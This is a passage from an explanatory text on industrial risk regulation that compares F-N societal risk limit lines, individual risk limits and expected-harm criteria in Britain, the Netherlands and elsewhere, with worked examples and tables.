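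The origin of the limits is harder to trace. DNV GL attributes them to the LPG study, which it dates to 1984, but TNO's researchers had deliberately left acceptability out of their technical report. The line for fixed installations is 0.001/N². DNV GL records that the government dropped the criteria for negligible risk in 1993 and stopped applying the line to accidents with fewer than ten deaths in 2004. The line therefore starts at ten deaths, where the limit is 1 in 100,000 a year.

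### Slope 1 and slope 2

The slope determines how much rarer an accident must be if it kills more people. An accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer if the slope is 1, and a hundred times rarer if it is 2. DNV GL's review also includes the lines used in Hong Kong and in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium.

| Limit line | 10 or more deaths | 100 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
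|---|---|---|---|
| British committee, 1991: 0.1/N | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| HSE, 2001, extended at slope 1: 0.01/N | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hong Kong: 0.001/N | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |
| Flanders: 0.01/N² | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million |
| Netherlands: 0.001/N² | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a billion |

(Flanders also prohibits accidents with more than 1,000 deaths altogether, and Hong Kong does so unless their frequency is below 1 in a billion a year.)

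TU Delft calls a line with slope 1 risk neutral and one with slope 2 risk averse. Suppose a plant can have only one kind of accident, which happens as often as the line permits. HSE's line, extended at slope 1, allows the plant 0.01 expected deaths a year whether the accident kills ten people or 1,000. The Dutch line allows 0.0001 if the accident kills ten people but only 0.000001 if it kills 1,000, so in effect each death in the larger accident counts a hundred times as much.

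Supporters of slope 2 appeal to the public's aversion to large accidents. The British committee chose slope 1 because it did not want to adjust for that aversion, although HSE wrote a year later that society was known to be averse to large accidents. Someone can therefore support a limit on large accidents without thinking that a death in a disaster is worse than a death on its own. Whether the public's aversion is justified is a separate question, and so is whether F-N lines of any slope lead to incoherent decisions.

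The choice determines whether the invented plant's toxic cloud is within the limit. HSE's line at slope 1 would permit an accident with 110 deaths about once in 11,000 years, and the cloud is nine times rarer than that. The Dutch line would permit such an accident only about once in 12 million years, so the cloud is 121 times too frequent.

### A limit for the whole country

The Dutch advisory committee on flood defences, which had devised the formula for individual risk based on the policy factor β, also proposed a method for societal risk. It started from the whole country, because a series of local decisions could add up to a risk that society as a whole would reject. TU Delft gives the criterion as:

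E + kσ ≤ 100β

E is the expected number of deaths a year nationwide from the activity. The standard deviation σ measures how much the number of deaths varies around this average. The weight k sets how much this variation counts, and the committee proposed k = 3. As before, β is higher for activities that people choose freely and benefit from.

The standard deviation of yearly deaths distinguishes the risk of one large accident from the risk of many small ones. If an accident has a yearly probability p and kills N people, the expected number of deaths is pN and the standard deviation is N√(p(1 − p)). A 1-in-100 chance of one death and a 1-in-10,000 chance of 100 deaths both have an expected 0.01 deaths a year, but the standard deviation is about 0.1 for the first and 1 for the second.

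| Yearly chance | Deaths | E | σ | E + 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0995 | 0.31 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 3.01 |

Expected deaths are equal, but the criterion treats the large accident as about ten times worse. (TU Delft's textbook gives its standard deviation as 0.1, because the formula there for the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, multiplies by N where it should multiply by N². With that figure the two risks would look almost the same.)

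To turn the national criterion into a limit for one site, suppose that the country has M independent sites, each with a yearly probability p of an accident that kills N people. Since p is tiny, the factor 1 − p is practically 1. The national figures are then:

E = MpN

σ = N√(Mp)

For rare, large accidents, E is small compared with kσ. Leaving it out of the criterion gives:

kN√(Mp) ≤ 100β

Squaring both sides and solving for p gives:

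p ≤ (100β/k)² / (M × N²)

This is a limit line with slope 2 and C = (100β/k)²/M. The slope is 2 because the standard deviation is proportional to N and to the square root of p. If an accident kills ten times as many people, p has to be a hundred times smaller to keep the standard deviation the same.

With β = 0.03, k = 3 and 1,000 sites, 100β/k is 1, so C = 1/1,000 = 0.001, which gives the Dutch line. Leaving out E makes little difference here. If all 1,000 sites were on the line with accidents that kill ten people, E would be 0.1 and 3σ would be 3, for a total of 3.1 against a limit of 3. For accidents with a single death, the total would be 4, a third above the limit, but the Dutch line no longer covers accidents that small.

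The site-level formula that TU Delft uses shows what the Dutch line would mean as a national policy, but the match between them doesn't explain why the line is where it is. The formula comes from a 1998 paper, published long after the Netherlands had begun using F-N limits. It also has three adjustable inputs and only one number to reproduce. The β of 0.03 is three times the value that the same method gives for the individual risk of living near a factory. With a β of 0.01, the limit for each site would be nine times stricter.

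The method is more useful where no limit exists yet. TU Delft applies the formula to the Netherlands' roughly 100 dike rings, which are areas enclosed by flood defences or high ground, with β = 0.1, the same value as for individual flood risk. This gives a line of about 0.11/N² for each dike ring, 110 times more lenient than the line for a chemical site. The higher β accounts for a factor of about 11, and dividing the national total among 100 places instead of 1,000 accounts for another factor of ten.

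### What should the limit cover?

A frequency limit means little unless we know which activities share it. If 1,000 British sites each had a 1-in-5,000 chance a year of killing 50 or more people, the country would have such an accident every five years on average. HSE's criterion therefore protects the country only if most sites stay far below it. If 1,000 Dutch sites were exactly on their line, the country would have an accident with ten or more deaths about once a century, and one with 100 or more about once in 10,000 years.

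HSE applies its criterion to "a single major industrial activity", for example all the chemical units that one company controls at one location. Two companies on neighbouring sites each get the full allowance, so people living between them could face twice the frequency that HSE considers just tolerable. If one company bought both sites and ran them as a single location, the sites would have to share one allowance, even though the danger had not changed.

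Transport makes the problem more obvious. HSE counts a whole cross-country pipeline or railway line as one activity, so a short line is allowed as much risk as a long one. The Dutch limit for transport, 0.01/N², applies to each kilometre of a route. DNV GL points out that this allows every 100 metres of route as much risk as an entire chemical site. A 100-kilometre route is therefore allowed as much risk as 1,000 sites. In Austria, the criterion for road tunnels grows with the square root of the tunnel's length, so a tunnel four times as long is allowed only twice the risk.

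The right unit for a societal limit depends partly on the reason for having one. If disasters are bad because they damage the whole country and people's trust in its government, the national total matters, regardless of which site has the accident. The British advisory committee also had a local reason, which was to ensure that no community beside a major route faced a higher societal risk than the people of Canvey.

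The committee combined this local limit with a second test based on the amount of trade. It divided the risk at Canvey by the tonnage of dangerous goods handled there, and multiplied the result by the tonnage at another port. For a port that handled 300,000 tonnes a year, this gave a line of about 0.01/N. If the port's risk was above that line, the committee wanted a fundamental assessment of whether the trade was worth it, even if the risk was below the local limit of 0.1/N. The same calculation for all of Britain's ports gave a national line, but the committee could not decide whether a risk above it, or above any other national level, was intolerable.

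HSE had tried to set a national limit for nuclear power, because the public faces the combined risk of a serious accident at any reactor. In 1988 it concluded that one considerable accident in 10,000 years, across a whole programme of modern reactors, would be just tolerable. Each reactor's share of such a limit depends on how many others there are. In a fleet of 20, each could have an accident once in 200,000 years, but in a fleet of 50, only once in 500,000 years. If the fleet was already at the limit, a company could add a reactor only if the owners of the existing ones made theirs safer first.

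By 1992 HSE had made a new comparison with Canvey, using a nuclear accident that would eventually kill between 100 and 1,000 people. It left the range wide because the number of deaths would depend on chance factors such as the weather. HSE estimated that a fleet of 20 to 50 modern reactors would have about the same chance as the installations at Canvey of killing some hundreds of people. If that chance is 1 in 5,000 a year for the whole fleet, it is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 250,000 for each reactor.

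HSE still thought there must be some maximum number of reactors the country could tolerate, but it no longer tried to derive that number from risk estimates. It did not know how safe future designs would be, and it expected competing companies to propose new stations one at a time. It also could not include in its calculations the risk from French reactors close enough for an accident to affect southern Britain. HSE therefore decided to limit the risk of a major accident at each plant. Whoever had to approve the next station would need to judge the combined risk from a very broad estimate and weigh it against the benefits of nuclear power.

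## The case for minimising expected harm instead

An F-N limit line sets a separate maximum frequency for every size of accident, and a plant fails if its curve rises above the line at any point. Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that this test gives inconsistent results and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. They propose that regulators instead minimise *expected disutility*, meaning the average harm from accidents.

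### Judging a plant by its worst point

Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, restate the argument for a workshop on risk criteria in Trondheim. If F(N) is the plant's curve and C(N) is the limit line, the plant's intolerability v is:

v = the largest value of F(N)/C(N) for any N

The plant passes if v is at most 1. A regulator who used the same measure to choose between designs would pick the one with the smallest v. Decision theorists call this a minimax rule, which means judging each option by its worst feature and choosing the one whose worst feature is least bad.

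Only that one point on the curve matters. Two invented plants, judged against the line 0.01/N, illustrate this. Plant A can have only one kind of accident, which kills 100 people and happens 0.00011 times a year. Plant B can have accidents of every size up to 1,000 deaths, and its curve is 0.0099/N, 1% below the line throughout.

| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| v | 1.1 | 0.99 |
| Verdict | fails | passes |
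| Expected deaths a year | 0.011 | 0.074 |
| Expected deaths a year in accidents that kill 100 or more | 0.011 | 0.033 |

(Plant B's expected deaths are 0.0099 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000), and the sum in brackets is about 7.49.)

The plant that passes kills nearly seven times as many people on average. Even if we count only accidents with 100 or more deaths, Plant B kills three times as many (last row of the table). Those accidents are slightly rarer at Plant B, but many of them are much larger. So the line is hard to defend by arguing that it exists to restrict disasters and that other rules deal with small accidents.

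Plant B is also realistic. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, assumes that F-N curves fall with a slope of 1, and cites past accidents in support. *F-N Criterion lines*, Høj's presentation at the Trondheim workshop, similarly compares two systems that both only just meet the same line, one with 0.01 expected deaths a year and the other with 0.075.

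Jongejan shows that a limit line also cannot trade off accidents of different sizes. Suppose an official finds a plant just acceptable when it kills ten people once in 100 years and 100 people once in 10,000 years, and draws a limit line that touches its curve at both sizes. The operator then makes the larger accident impossible. The line still limits ten-death accidents to 0.0101 a year, barely above their previous rate, which would be right only if killing 100 people were no worse than killing ten. If every death counts equally, ten-death accidents could happen 0.011 times a year without making the plant worse than the one the official accepted. If harm grows with the square of the number of deaths, they could happen 0.02 times a year, twice as often as before.

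### Two failures that add up to a pass

Evans and Verlander regard inconsistency as the more serious objection. If two systems are each intolerable, the combined system should also be intolerable when judged against the sum of their limits.

According to Jongejan, they illustrated the problem with two airlines. Suppose the limit for each airline is 1/N crashes a year, where N is the number of people killed in each crash. The first airline flies small aircraft and has 0.12 crashes a year that each kill ten people. The second flies large aircraft and has 0.012 crashes a year that each kill 100. Their limits are 0.1 and 0.01, so each airline exceeds its limit by 20%.

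The two can also be treated as one system with a limit of 2/N. Crashes that kill ten or more people happen 0.132 times a year, against a limit of 0.2, and crashes that kill 100 or more happen 0.012 times a year, against a limit of 0.02. The larger ratio of frequency to limit is 0.66, so the combined system passes. Evans and Høj use frequencies of 0.1 and 0.01, at which both systems are just tolerable, and get a ratio of 0.55 for the combined system.

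This happens because each airline exceeds its limit at one size of accident and is far below it at the other. Pooling the limits lets each airline's excess fit within the other's unused allowance. The reverse cannot happen. Two airlines that pass separately also pass together, because if both curves are below their lines at every N, their sum is below the sum of the lines.

Refusing to add the limits together when airlines merge does not solve the problem. Under HSE's rule of one allowance per major industrial activity, the merged airline would fail, with 0.132 crashes a year against a limit of 0.1. But if the airlines stay separate and swap half their fleets, each has 0.06 small crashes and 0.006 large ones a year. That total of 0.066 is below the limit, so both pass, even though the same aircraft fly the same routes and kill the same number of people. A limit on expected deaths would avoid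 this problem, because each airline has 1.2 expected deaths a year before and after the swap.

The swap also shows which principle of decision theory the line violates. Köhler and Høj's *Introduction to Acceptance Criteria* bases its approach on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Under the theorem, anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy a few conditions must act as if maximising the expected value of some measure of how good the outcomes are. One of the conditions implies that if you are indifferent between two options, you should also be indifferent between either option and a coin toss to choose one. Evans and Høj's two systems tie at v = 1. A coin toss between them halves the frequency of each accident and gives v = 0.55, so the line violates the condition by ranking the coin toss above both systems.

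Real operators can redraw their boundaries. Jongejan notes that a company might avoid exceeding a Dutch line by splitting a large plant into smaller legal entities. The limit on individual risk used to prevent this, because the new companies would have endangered each other's staff and one would almost certainly have had to close. The Netherlands dropped that provision in 2004.

The Dutch limit per kilometre of transport route raises a similar problem. Jongejan compares two 25-kilometre routes, the first of which is exactly at the limit along its whole length. On the second, one kilometre is five times over the limit and the other 24 carry very little risk. The first route passes and the second fails, although the second has little more than a fifth of the first's total risk. The limit is easier to defend in this case, because the people beside the dangerous kilometre face five times the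 risk it allows, and the low risk elsewhere on the route does not protect them. A regulator therefore has a reason to fail the second route if the aim is to protect each community, but not if it is to limit the national death toll.

### Extra weight for large accidents

Minimising expected harm does not require treating 100 deaths in one accident as equal to 100 separate deaths. Let f(n) be the yearly frequency of accidents that kill exactly n people, and let u(n) be a number that expresses how bad such an accident is. Expected disutility is then:

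f(1) × u(1) + f(2) × u(2) + f(3) × u(3) + …

If u(n) = n, this is the expected number of deaths. If u(n) = n^α, with α above 1, each death counts for more when more people die in the same accident. HSE's inspectors used a measure of this kind, called a risk integral, for quick estimates of societal risk.

At the plant on the coast, where the fire kills two people and the rarer toxic cloud kills 110, the exponent determines how much each contributes:

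| α | Weight of each death in the cloud | Fire | Cloud | Cloud's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0011 | 85% |
| 1.4 | 6.6 | 0.00026 | 0.0072 | 96% |
| 2 | 110 | 0.0004 | 0.121 | 99.7% |

The choice of α can change what the operator should do. Suppose it can afford either to prevent the fire altogether or to make the cloud 10% less frequent. With α = 1, preventing the fire does almost twice as much good. With α = 1.4, making the cloud less frequent does more good, and with α = 2 it does far more.

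Analysts often interpret the risk integral as an expected disutility, but Jongejan follows the decision theorist Tim Bedford in urging care. In expected utility theory, a risk-averse person would rather lose ten lives for certain than face an even chance of losing none or 20. That preference concerns uncertainty about the total number of deaths, whereas the exponent in the risk integral expresses how much worse one large accident is than several small ones with the same total. Bedford therefore treats accidents of each size as a separate kind of harm. For rare accidents this gives nearly the same formula, but only if the badness of one accident does not depend on which others happen. Jongejan doubts that people judge accidents this way, since a run of smaller accidents could well affect how they judge the next one.

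HSE itself moved away from giving large accidents extra weight. In its guidance, it told inspectors to rely on expected deaths rather than the risk integral, because research had questioned the use of an explicit mathematical aversion to large accidents. HSE derived a threshold by extending its 50-death criterion along a line of slope 1 and converting that line into 75,000 expected deaths, evidently per million years, or 0.075 a year. It put the bottom of the tolerable region at 520, or about 0.0005 a year. The plant on the coast, with 0.0013 expected deaths a year, is between the two.

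The conversion shows that a line does little to fix total expected deaths, because the total also depends on the largest accident counted. HSE placed the lower boundary "two orders of magnitude" below the upper one, but the converted figures, 75,000 and 520, differ by a factor of 144. Stopping the upper line at accidents with 1,000 deaths and the lower one at 100 would explain the difference. Each time the largest possible accident grows tenfold, the line 0.01/N allows another 0.023 expected deaths a year, so the line alone sets no upper limit on the total.

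For a system with only one kind of accident, the slope of a limit line has the same effect as the exponent α. Høj uses this to calculate the monetary values that steep lines imply. If preventing a single death is worth 7 million Swiss francs, slope 2 values preventing an accident with 100 deaths at 70 billion francs, and one with 1,000 deaths at 7 trillion. Slope 3 would value preventing the larger accident at 7,000 trillion francs, while the world's yearly income is below 100 trillion. If the extra weight on large accidents is meant to represent evacuations, lost production and political upheaval, Høj would estimate those consequences directly, which would also let an analyst count the evacuation at Seveso.

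### Costs instead of limits

A regulator who relied on cost-benefit analysis alone would not need to set a maximum risk. Low-risk plants would still have to adopt cheap precautions, and high-risk plants could refuse expensive ones.

In 2001 HSE generally valued the prevention of a death at about £1 million. This meant an average person would pay about £10 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000. If 100,000 people each paid this, they would spend £1 million and prevent one death on average. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public: appraisal guidance* recommends wider use of such values to make decisions more consistent, which would mean more spending on safety in some areas and less in others.

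A uniform F-N line ignores these differences in cost. Jongejan argues that demanding the same societal limit everywhere confuses equity with efficiency. Individual limits protect each person's claim to safety, but a societal limit is meant to balance the harm of disasters against the cost of preventing them, and that cost varies from place to place. The Dutch government let Schiphol airport exceed the line for industrial sites because compliance would have been too expensive.

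Dutch flood policy took costs into account from the start. When Jongejan compared it with industrial safety policy in 2008, dike standards varied with the costs and benefits of protection, and the cost-benefit analyses counted deaths linearly, so 100 deaths were 100 times as bad as one. The limit line for industry has a slope of 2, which means the permitted frequency of accidents falls with the square of the number of deaths. If one death is valued at €1 million, 100 deaths in a flood would count as €100 million under the linear method and €10 billion under a quadratic one. Jongejan expected that deaths could dominate the calculations for dikes if they were counted quadratically. He also considered having industry drop its limit lines and use expected deaths, but thought this unlikely to capture the anxiety that large accidents cause.

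*Formal Criteria Derived from Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Faber, 2023) proposes a minimum for safety spending rather than a maximum for risk. It uses the Life Quality Index, which combines income, life expectancy and the share of life that people spend at work. With Faber's Swiss figures, society should be willing to give up as much as 5.7% of the income available for safety to lengthen lives by 1%. A design is unacceptable if its owner has left out a measure that would have been worthwhile at that rate. Faber justifies the change by arguing that nobody may knowingly take a life, even that of an unknown member of a group, so it is meaningless to call a risk of death "acceptable". But this premise counts against his method too, since the best affordable design will still kill people whom a more expensive one would have saved.

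### What the critics leave unsettled

HSE objects that a pure utility test sets no upper bound on risk. It believes that society rejects some risks because death is too likely for the people exposed, and others because the consequences are too extreme "however small the likelihood". This is a good objection to using cost-benefit analysis alone, but not to every use of expected harm. Evans and Høj allow for a threshold of expected disutility that a system must not exceed, and such thresholds add up consistently when systems combine. Such a threshold would still not stop a plant from concentrating its risk on two neighbours, which the equity criterion is meant to prevent.

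Minimising expected harm would also not rule out extreme consequences. Any disaster with a finite disutility becomes tolerable if it is rare enough. But the same is true of a sloping F-N line, unless the regulator adds a cut-off like the Flemish ban on accidents with more than 1,000 deaths.

Agreeing on the weights is harder. HSE says there are no generally accepted values for comparing a child's death with an old person's, or for the dread of cancer or the fear of harming future generations. Even the value of preventing a death is unsettled. Jongejan reports that official figures for road deaths in north-western Europe ranged from about €250,000 to €3 million.

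A line has the same problem, because anyone who chooses its slope also chooses a weight for large accidents, perhaps without noticing. But people have to agree on less to set a line. British ministers could call the remaining risk at Canvey just tolerable without assigning a value to 500 deaths, and HSE could base a criterion on that judgement. To rank two plants, the critics' method first needs a value for every size of accident.

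The inconsistencies also matter less if officials use a line only to decide where to look more closely. HSE treats its criteria as guidelines, and says that F-N curves have proved "a helpful tool if used sensibly". Jongejan shows that lines conflict with expected utility theory, but still thinks they can be a practical way to roughly balance risk against other interests. If Plant A fails a screening test, the operator has to pay for a closer study, which is tolerable. Plant B is the greater worry because it would pass without a closer study. An inspector can reduce that danger by also checking expected deaths, which the same risk analysis provides. For flood defences, Jongejan suggests that analysts could show politicians the F-N curve for each option next to its financial balance, without a line, and let them weigh the two.

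The criticism has not displaced F-N criteria. HSE adopted its 50-death criterion four years after Evans and Verlander's article. According to *Tolerability of societal risk criteria*, F-N charts are the most widely used societal criteria among authorities that consider risk explicitly in dam safety. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS) and its partners wrote in their invitation to the Trondheim meeting, *Workshop on Risk Acceptance Criteria in Civil Engineering Decision Making*, that professionals have long known that their field has no commonly accepted rationale for deciding how safe is safe enough. The programme, listed in IABSE's *Task Group 1.6 Events*, included a talk by Gerhard Ersdal of the Norwegian petroleum safety regulator on whether future regulation could do without acceptance criteria, and group work on whether the participants had any common ground.

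## The case for keeping both limits

Baybutt (2012), in *Understanding risk tolerance criteria*, notes that analysts derive individual risk and the F-N curve from one list of accidents, with the same frequencies and consequences. The argument for keeping both limits is that each measure includes important information that analysts cannot recover from the other.

### People and accidents in one table

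Imagine a table with a row for each person near a plant and a column for each possible accident. Suppose there are three residents and three accidents, each of which happens once in 1,000 years and kills one resident.

| | Accident A | Accident B | Accident C | Individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident 1 | dies | – | – | 1 in 1,000 |
| Resident 2 | – | dies | – | 1 in 1,000 |
| Resident 3 | – | – | dies | 1 in 1,000 |
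| Deaths | 1 | 1 | 1 | |

A person's individual risk is the sum of the frequencies of the accidents in their row that kill them. The F-N curve shows, for each number N, the total frequency of the accidents whose columns contain N or more deaths.

If accident A kills all three residents and B and C kill nobody, the deaths move along the rows, so each resident still has a risk of 1 in 1,000. But the frequency of accidents with three deaths rises from zero to 1 in 1,000. If each accident instead kills only Resident 1, the deaths move up the columns, so the F-N curve is the same as at the start. But Resident 1 now has a risk of 3 in 1,000, and the other two have none. Expected deaths are 0.003 a year in every version, because the table always contains three deaths.

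Real analyses often give each person a probability of dying in a particular accident. If an accident gives each of 200 people a 50% chance of dying, it might kill about 100 people every time, or it might kill all 200 half the time and nobody otherwise. Each person's risk is the same in both cases, but the F-N curve is different. To draw it, the analyst also has to know which people would die together.

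### One death a century, in three ways

Three hypothetical places each have 0.01 expected deaths a year. In the first, ten people live alone in separate cottages, and each has a gas tank with a 1-in-1,000 chance a year of killing its owner. The second is a town of 10,000 people, where each person has a tank with a 1-in-a-million chance a year of killing its owner. No tank can harm anyone else, and the tanks fail independently. The third is a town of the same size with no tanks, but a nearby plant has a 1-in-a-million chance a year of killing all 10,000 people at once.

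| | Individual risk | Dutch individual limit (1 in a million) | Largest accident | Dutch line (0.001/N², from ten deaths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten cottages | 1 in 1,000 | exceeded 1,000 times | 1 death | not exceeded |
| Town with tanks | 1 in a million | just met | 1 death | not exceeded |
| Town beside plant | 1 in a million | just met | 10,000 deaths | exceeded 100,000 times |

The cottages exceed only the individual limit, and the town beside the plant exceeds only the societal one. For an accident with 10,000 deaths, the Dutch line allows a frequency of 0.001/10,000², or 1 in 100 billion a year. The town with tanks is within both limits, although it has the same number of expected deaths as the other two places.

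The cottages and the town with tanks pass the societal test because the line starts at ten deaths. (Separate failures could kill all ten cottagers in the same year, but the probability is 1 in 10³⁰.) Before 2004 the line also covered smaller accidents and allowed a fatal accident at most once in 1,000 years, so both places would have exceeded it tenfold.

The British result is different. HSE's line, extended at slope 1, is 0.01/N, which is exactly 1 in a million for 10,000 deaths, so the town beside the plant is just tolerable. The other two places are too, if the line extends down to a single death. All three get the same result because the line allows 0.01 expected deaths a year at a place with only one size of accident, whatever that size is. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), a paper that looks to other industries for ways of setting limits, notes that many regulators use the same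 threshold of 1 in a million for individual risk, while their societal thresholds vary more.

Someone who thinks that 10,000 deaths at once are no worse than 10,000 separate deaths may prefer the British line, since it treats the two towns alike. But that person still has a reason to want a societal limit as well as an individual one. If the town beside the plant grew to 100,000 people, nobody's individual risk would change, but the plant would exceed even the British line tenfold.

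Minimising expected disutility, as Evans and Verlander propose, would not make the individual limit redundant either. Expected disutility depends only on the sizes and frequencies of accidents, so it is the same for the ten cottages as for the town with tanks, however much extra weight it gives to large accidents. No formula that uses only individual risks can distinguish the two towns. A regulator who cares about both differences needs one measure of who bears the risk and another of how many people die together.

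The second measure could instead be a cap on expected disutility. If the disutility of an accident is the square of its death toll, expected disutility is 0.01 a year for the town with tanks and 100 a year for the town beside the plant. A cap between those figures could distinguish between the towns as well as the Dutch F-N line does.

### HSE's two grounds for rejecting a risk

In 2001, HSE explained why individual risk alone could not mark the top of the tolerable region. A risk may be unacceptable because it is too high for someone exposed to it, or "because of the repercussions of an activity or event on wider society". High individual risks usually cause societal concern too, but HSE said that societal concern does not always mean individual risk is high. Society can reject a hazard that poses a low risk to the average person, for example because the risk falls unfairly on children or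 the elderly.

Even if high individual risks nearly always cause societal concern, a societal limit drawn on an F-N curve can't replace the individual limit, because "societal concern" in HSE's sense covers much more than the curve does. The public might be outraged at the danger to the ten cottagers, but on the curve it looks the same as the danger in the town with tanks.

An experiment that could destroy the world is an extreme example of HSE's second ground. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2000) discusses physicists' claim that the chance of such a catastrophe was at most 2 in 100 million. For each person, that risk is 50 times lower than the Dutch individual limit, but with six billion people alive in 2000, it came to 120 expected deaths. Kent argues that because people are normally risk averse, if they would refuse an experiment that was certain to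 kill 120 people, they should refuse this one too. The argument shows that a limit on individual risk is not enough, but because it relies on expected deaths, a cap on expected deaths would also rule out the experiment.

Operators can also meet an individual limit by spreading a risk without reducing it. Suppose a job carries a 1-in-200 chance of death each year for anyone who does it full time. If five workers share the job equally, each has a risk of 1 in 1,000, which is HSE's maximum for workers, but the average number of deaths stays the same. According to Baybutt, HSE favours calculating risk for a hypothetical person partly because this avoids rotating workers to meet the limit. If the hypothetical person does the job full time, the calculated risk stays at 1 in 200 however many people share the work.

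ALARP is still needed even when both limits are met. If ten million people had the safer kind of tank, an average of ten would die each year, one at a time, and the tanks would still pass both Dutch tests.

### What each limit guarantees

The two measures are independent only up to a point, because both are tied to expected deaths. Suppose that K people are exposed to a hazard and nobody's individual risk is above r. Expected deaths are the sum of the K individual risks, so:

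expected deaths ≤ K × r

Now consider only the accidents that kill n or more people. Their combined frequency is F(n), and each of them kills at least n people, so they contribute at least n × F(n) to expected deaths. That contribution cannot be larger than the total, so n × F(n) ≤ K × r, and therefore:

F(n) ≤ K × r / n

(This is a version of Markov's inequality, a standard result in probability theory.)

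For 10,000 people who each face a risk of 1 in a million a year, the formula limits accidents with ten or more deaths to at most one in 1,000 years. No tighter general bound is possible. If these people lived in 1,000 households of ten, and each household had its own tank that would kill all ten members once in a million years, the frequency would be exactly 1 in 1,000 a year. The Dutch line allows only 1 in 100,000 a year, so the individual limit permits accidents of that size a hundred times as often as the Dutch line does.

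The formula also gives the largest number of exposed people for which the individual limit alone keeps a site within the F-N line. For a Dutch site, that number is 31. With 32, an accident that killed all of them once in a million years would be slightly too frequent. For the British maximum of 1 in 10,000 and the line 0.01/N, the number is 100, but hardly any major hazard exposes so few people.

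A societal limit guarantees even less about individual risk. Any accident that kills a particular person counts towards F(1), the yearly frequency of accidents with at least one death, so nobody's individual risk can be higher than F(1). If HSE's line extends down to one death, it caps individual risk at 1 in 100 a year, a hundred times the British maximum for the public. The Dutch line caps a person's risk from accidents with ten or more deaths at 1 in 100,000 a year, ten times the individual limit, and doesn't cap the risk from smaller accidents.

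A cap on expected deaths bounds both measures. If expected deaths are at most m a year, nobody's individual risk is above m, and F(n) is at most m/n. But no single value of m gives sensible results for both:

- HSE's inspectors used 0.075 expected deaths a year as the top of the tolerable region. On its own, this cap would let a plant expose one neighbour to a 7.5% chance of death every year.
- A cap of 1 in a million would guarantee the Dutch individual limit. But a plant with 10,000 neighbours would then have to keep their average risk below 1 in 10 billion.
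- To guarantee the Dutch line for accidents with up to 10,000 deaths, the cap would have to be 1 in 10 million. A plant with a single neighbour would then fail even if that person's risk was only a fifth of the Dutch individual limit.

A cap on expected deaths can therefore supplement the two limits, but it is either far too loose or far too strict to replace them.

### Floods, where one number is enough

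Engineers can sometimes convert both limits into a single requirement, as TU Delft does for dike rings. Its example has only one kind of accident, a flood that kills a tenth of the residents, so the probability of a flood determines both the individual risk and the F-N curve.

The individual limit allows a flood once in 10,000 years, however many people live in the area. The societal line, about 0.11/N², becomes stricter as the population grows:

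| Residents | Deaths in a flood | Individual limit allows a flood once in | Societal line allows a flood once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10,000 years | 900 years |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 years | 91,000 years |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 years | 9 million years |

The two limits are equally strict at about 330 residents. Below that number the individual limit determines how safe the dike must be, and above it the societal limit does. TU Delft's engineers also calculate the level of protection that makes economic sense, and design for the strictest of the three results. They need both limits because neither is stricter at every population size.

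### Individual risk as a surrogate

HSE has also used individual risk in place of societal risk when advising on new buildings near hazardous sites. In 1992 HSE wrote that the individual in its calculations was "taken as a surrogate for the whole population", because societal risk was difficult to calculate. It used a stricter individual limit for larger developments. It advised against homes where a resident's yearly chance of a "dangerous dose" was above 1 in 100,000, but against a large housing estate where the chance was above 1 in a million. (A dangerous dose causes severe distress to everyone who receives it and kills about 1% of them.)

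The inequality K × r shows why this can work. A group of 25 people, each with a 1-in-100,000 chance of a dangerous dose a year, has an expected 0.00025 doses a year, as does an estate of 250 people at 1 in a million. The stricter limit offsets the estate's larger population, but an estate of 2,500 people at the same individual risk would have ten times as many expected doses, so HSE has to consider the size of large developments separately. Its current method, for example, puts a workplace with 100 or more people in one building into a more sensitive class than a workplace with fewer.

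The surrogate fails when a population grows in steps. O'Donnell (2009) explains in *Recent developments in the use of societal risk assessment* that HSE's planning advice considered the people in a proposed development but not those already living nearby. Ten estates of 250 people could each pass in turn, and a single accident could then reach 2,500 people. HSE had recognised the danger by 1992, after assessing more than 5,000 proposals in 15 years. Each would have added very little to the national risk, but without controls the total would eventually have been significant. HSE's online advice tool still cannot account for gradual building. HSE expects planning authorities to consider it, and under government guidance they should also watch for developers who split a large project into applications too small to require consultation.

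In 2005 an explosion and fire destroyed much of the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London. In *Recommendations on land use* (2008), the board that investigated the accident criticised the planning system, partly for ignoring the total population at risk near a site. O'Donnell reports HSE estimates that about 50 of some 1,400 major hazard sites had more than a 1-in-5,000 chance a year of an accident that could harm 50 or more people. Some of these sites may also have posed high individual risks, so the count does not prove that all 50 met the individual limit while exceeding the societal one. But planning advice based on individual risk had evidently not kept every site within the societal limit.

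O'Donnell adds that HSE was testing a map of expected deaths for each hectare around a plant. Squares with more than 0.01 expected deaths a year were red, meaning further building was inadvisable. The advice would then take account of people already living or working there. But a square could reach that level with ten people at an annual risk of 1 in 1,000 or with 1,000 people at 1 in 100,000, and a planner could not tell from the map whether they would die in the same accident.

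A practical objection to societal limits is that an operator cannot control how many people live nearby. A plant might meet the limit when it opens and exceed it 20 years later, even though nothing on the site has changed. *Recommendations on land use* suggests that the people who develop land around an existing site could be held responsible for at least the increase in societal risk. It adds that most respondents to an HSE consultation wanted whoever increased the risk to pay for any extra safety measures. Any growth in the nearby population can cause this problem under a societal limit, but under an individual limit it arises only when someone builds where the risk is already too high.

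## How Britain and the Netherlands apply the two limits today

If a plant exceeds a limit, its operator may have to close it or spend money on safety, or may not have to do anything, depending on the limit's legal force. In both countries, the individual limit has more legal force than the societal one.

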